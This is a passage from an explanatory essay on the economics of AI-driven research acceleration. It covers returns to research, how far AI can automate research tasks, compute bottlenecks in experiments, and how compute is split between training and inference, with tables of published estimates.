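The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. The exponent σ describes how much extra research effort adds, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Effort is AuX rather than uX because AI systems do the research in this version, so a better model gets more research out of each chip. Dividing both sides by A gives

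growth rate of A = θ(uX)^σ A^(φ + σ − 1)

Growth fades as A rises if φ + σ is below 1, stays steady if the sum is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Small differences in the sum have large effects, as the table shows for a developer whose capability initially grows at 18 per cent a year.

| φ + σ | Growth rate after 10 years | Growth rate after 20 years | Capability after 20 years (start = 1) |
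|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.2% | 10.5% | 15 |
| 1.0 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 37 |
| 1.2 | 28.1% | 64.3% | 581 |

In the last row, capability becomes infinite in year 28, so something outside the equation must limit its growth before then. *GATE* includes such a limit by slowing software progress as efficiency approaches a physical maximum. The speed of progress has halved by the time efficiency is halfway to that maximum, measured in orders of magnitude.

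Feldman's law that growth is proportional to the share reinvested is the special case in which φ is 0 and σ is 1. If φ and σ are both 0.5, growth is also steady, but tripling the research share raises the growth rate by only 73 per cent.

The two exponents combine into a single number, the return to research:

r = σ/(1 − φ)

The parameter r is roughly the number of times capability doubles when research effort doubles. As long as φ is below 1, growth accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

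When r is below 1 and compute is fixed, services in the distant future are proportional to (1 − u)u^(r/(1 − r)), which is highest when the research share u equals r. If r is 0.5, the best constant share in the long run is one half. Feldman's λ has no best constant value in the machine model, because a higher share always overtakes a lower one eventually.

The developer with a share of 0.6 may therefore take much longer to overtake the one with 0.2 when r is below 1. If σ is 1 and the two start with growth of 18 and 6 per cent respectively, overtaking takes 5.8 years when r is 1, 6.7 years when r is 0.83, and 16.7 years when r is 0.5. If r is below about 0.39, the developer with the higher share never overtakes the other.

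If compute grows at a steady rate, the result is even further from Feldman's. Capability growth then settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute, whatever the research share u. A developer that raises u gets better models at every later date, but in the long run they improve no faster than before.

### Estimates of the return to research

We can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of capability by the growth rate of research effort over a period when both grew steadily. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents his own estimate alongside several earlier ones.

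| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running existing models more cheaply | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. The last row comes from Tadepalli, who estimates that the compute needed to run AI at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff at leading developers grew by a factor of about 2.4.

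Both figures are open to dispute. The first averages four sources whose growth rates run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Using a single source would put r anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4. The second counts researchers but not the compute they use in experiments. Tadepalli mentions an alternative measure that includes compute and grows at 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. Dividing by that gives an r of 0.8, at which growth fades.

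### Research that AI cannot do

So far the equations have let AI do all the research. Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do, and two things then have to improve. One is efficiency, the work that AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can do. The other is the share of tasks it can do at all. (He calls this share "capability", a narrower meaning than that of A.)

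If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. If AI did half of all research tasks at no cost, research could reach about six times what the same people would achieve alone, given the ease of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli assumes. If AI did 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times, but only ten times if every piece of research needed the tasks in fixed proportions.

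If only the share of tasks done by AI grows, compute runs short because the developer must spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Total research can then never exceed what the people and the existing AI researchers supply together. Growth keeps accelerating only if both improvements come fast enough.

Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to estimate how quickly the share of automated tasks is growing. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. He combines the growth of this horizon with data on how long tasks take people, and finds that each time the horizon doubles, AI automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

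After removing the part of this progress that came from larger training runs, he estimates the return on this side at 3.45, well above the required 1. The return on efficiency is lower, at 1.07. He then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion in AI progress. The draws also show that knowing only the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty.

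The estimate of the share of tasks assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while much real research has neither. If AI is slower to learn tasks that lack these features, people will remain a bottleneck for longer than the trend in time horizons implies.

Economic history suggests that the last tasks matter a great deal. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would have happened if American business had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving its machines for the tasks it had already automated. They find that 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. (They identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they themselves call heroic.)

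They then simulate an economy that gradually automates both production and research. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite, but not until about 2060. In both cases automation speeds up research, which speeds up automation. The tasks still left to people keep this process slow, and growth explodes only once every task is automated.

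### Research that needs more compute

Even AI systems that could do every research task would need chips to test their ideas. Whether more thinking can replace experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Weitzman estimated at 0.4 for Soviet machines and workers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate this elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

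One estimate of how easily compute and researchers can replace each other uses changes in each company's research compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A large increase means the two are good substitutes. This method gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so plentiful AI researchers could largely make up for scarce compute. In that case, growth accelerates if φ + σ is above 1, as in the general equation.

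But developers also have to test ideas at close to the size of their largest models, and those models keep growing. These experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count such experiments instead of raw compute, they estimate the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

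Better algorithms don't relax this limit, because they also increase the effective size of the largest models, and experiments have to grow to match. Research effort then depends only on compute, and growth accelerates only if φ alone is above 1. A φ above 1 seems unlikely, since a fixed team of human researchers would then have made ever faster progress without AI.

The authors repeated both estimates in several ways:

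| Data or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu regard these results as qualitatively similar, but the elasticity of 0.89 is an exception because compute eventually becomes a bottleneck at any value below 1.

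There is an argument for each version. Accounting for the size of the largest models changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the data on experiments are poor. The authors had only one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. An error in that ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but any change over time would distort the result, especially in the second version. With only 27 observations, neither estimate is strong evidence.

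AI researchers might also learn to get more information from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is as informative as the full one, a developer can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments doesn't change the conditions for accelerating growth, but it would weaken the bottleneck if it improved along with the models.

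Compute can limit progress in another way, because some algorithms only help large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributed a factor of about 2,700 of this to changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining factor of about 2.6 would have been available at any size. If future ideas are similar, a developer with a fixed X would soon run out of improvements it could use. But developers may have found this kind of algorithm because they were planning larger models, and might look for other kinds if their compute stopped growing.

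### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly one generation of AI raises the productivity of the research behind the next, which avoids modeling each research task. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the score.

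They take r to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. Each doubling of efficiency then has to double research effort, or progress slows. The 4.5 points together therefore have to double research effort, so each has to contribute about 15 per cent.

The available evidence suggests less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, so each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain in productivity.

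Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain comes to only 4 per cent a point. People's work is also just one part of research, so making them faster raises total research effort by a smaller factor.

But the threshold is as uncertain as the gain. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, below the 9 per cent implied by the staff survey. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r unless progress has sped up too.

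An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two steps with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, the total cost of training falls only by half. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down until AI began to improve the other step.

AI might also get better at research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all tasks, because a computer can check whether a training method is faster but not whether a business plan is sound. Users would then gain little from a higher research share. An algorithm that only helps with AI research is non-rival, since it can run on any number of chips, but economically it is close to Feldman's machine tool because it benefits users only once it has helped produce something they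 want.

### Training a model once and running it many times

In Feldman's model, doubling the capital in both sectors doubles output. Epoch AI argues that doubling an AI developer's compute should more than double its output, because the developer can train a model once and run any number of copies, while human workers each have to be trained separately.

Let T be the compute that goes into training a model and I the compute for running it. Twice as much I runs twice as many copies, so output is proportional to I. The developer can also get the same output with less inference by training the model more, for example on extra data so that a smaller model performs as well as a larger one. If ten times the training compute lets it cut inference by a factor of 10^c, then

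output is proportional to I × T^c

Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling both T and I then multiplies output by four.

This can't continue forever, because each method of exchanging training for inference works over a limited range, usually a few orders of magnitude even when developers combine several methods. More training also eventually stops improving a model's work on a given task. Increasing returns are still possible, since they only require the exchange to work near the current balance of training and inference, but they last only for some number of doublings.

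Epoch AI also considers an economy in which AI makes the chips. Half the chips train AI and the other half run it, and all the output is new chips. If c is 1 and the stock of chips starts out growing at 50 per cent a year, the stock becomes infinite in the equations after about 3.1 years. Steady growth at the initial rate would have multiplied it by less than five over the same period. Chips are used to make more chips, as machines are used to make more machines in Feldman's model, but a growing stock of chips also trains better AI, which produces chips more quickly. The example leaves out depreciation and assumes that only AI labour limits chip production, so it illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast.

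The same exchange between training and inference suggests how to divide compute between them. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If c is 1, the developer can use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for inference, giving users the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. In general, total compute is lowest when training's share is c/(1 + c).

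The share is one half when c is 1. *GATE* assumes that one order of magnitude of training is worth one to two orders of magnitude of inference, so the share is between one half and two thirds. Spending on training and inference would differ by more than a factor of ten only if c were below 0.1 or above 10. Epoch AI therefore expects the two to be comparable, unless developers have already exhausted the known ways of trading one for the other. This expectation also assumes that developers know how much people will use a model before they train it, but OpenAI's shortages suggest that they don't.

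Most research compute goes to experiments rather than to training the models that people use, so OpenAI's roughly even split between research and serving in 2025 isn't direct evidence for this argument. In 2024 OpenAI spent only about $0.5 billion on final training runs and $1.8 billion on inference. That ratio of about one to four still fits Epoch AI's prediction that neither training nor inference will outweigh the other by a factor of ten. The argument doesn't cover how much to spend on experiments, which depends on r.

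### What a developer learns from its users

Besides bringing in revenue, serving users may also improve the models. *GATE* notes that developers can update a model with new data after its release. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which more capable AI leads to more economic activity, which produces more training data. In Feldman's model, by contrast, running the textile mills never makes the machine-building plants more productive.

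We can add this to the first equation by letting serving compute raise capability too, at a lower rate κ:

growth rate of A = θuX + κ(1 − u)X

If κX is 0.05 and θX is still 0.3, the developer with a research share of 0.2 grows at 10 per cent a year and the one with 0.6 grows at 20 per cent. The second overtakes the first after 6.9 years instead of 5.8, because the first learns more from serving users. If a developer learned as much from serving as from research, raising the research share would reduce service to users without speeding up growth.

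Research and use may also depend on each other. A developer learns little from an experiment on how to make a model more helpful if it has no examples of what people ask for. If growth were proportional to u(1 − u), where u is the share of compute given to research, it would be fastest at u = 1/2, and a developer that gave all its compute to research would learn nothing. In Feldman's model, by contrast, the capital-goods sector grew fastest when it kept every machine it made.

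How much this matters depends on where the useful data come from. AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress came from filtering existing text, which needs no users and probably works only once. Much of the rest came from exercises that developers build or buy for the later stages of training, and AI systems may increasingly produce these themselves. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data, so outsiders cannot yet say whether κ is large enough to affect the choice of research share.
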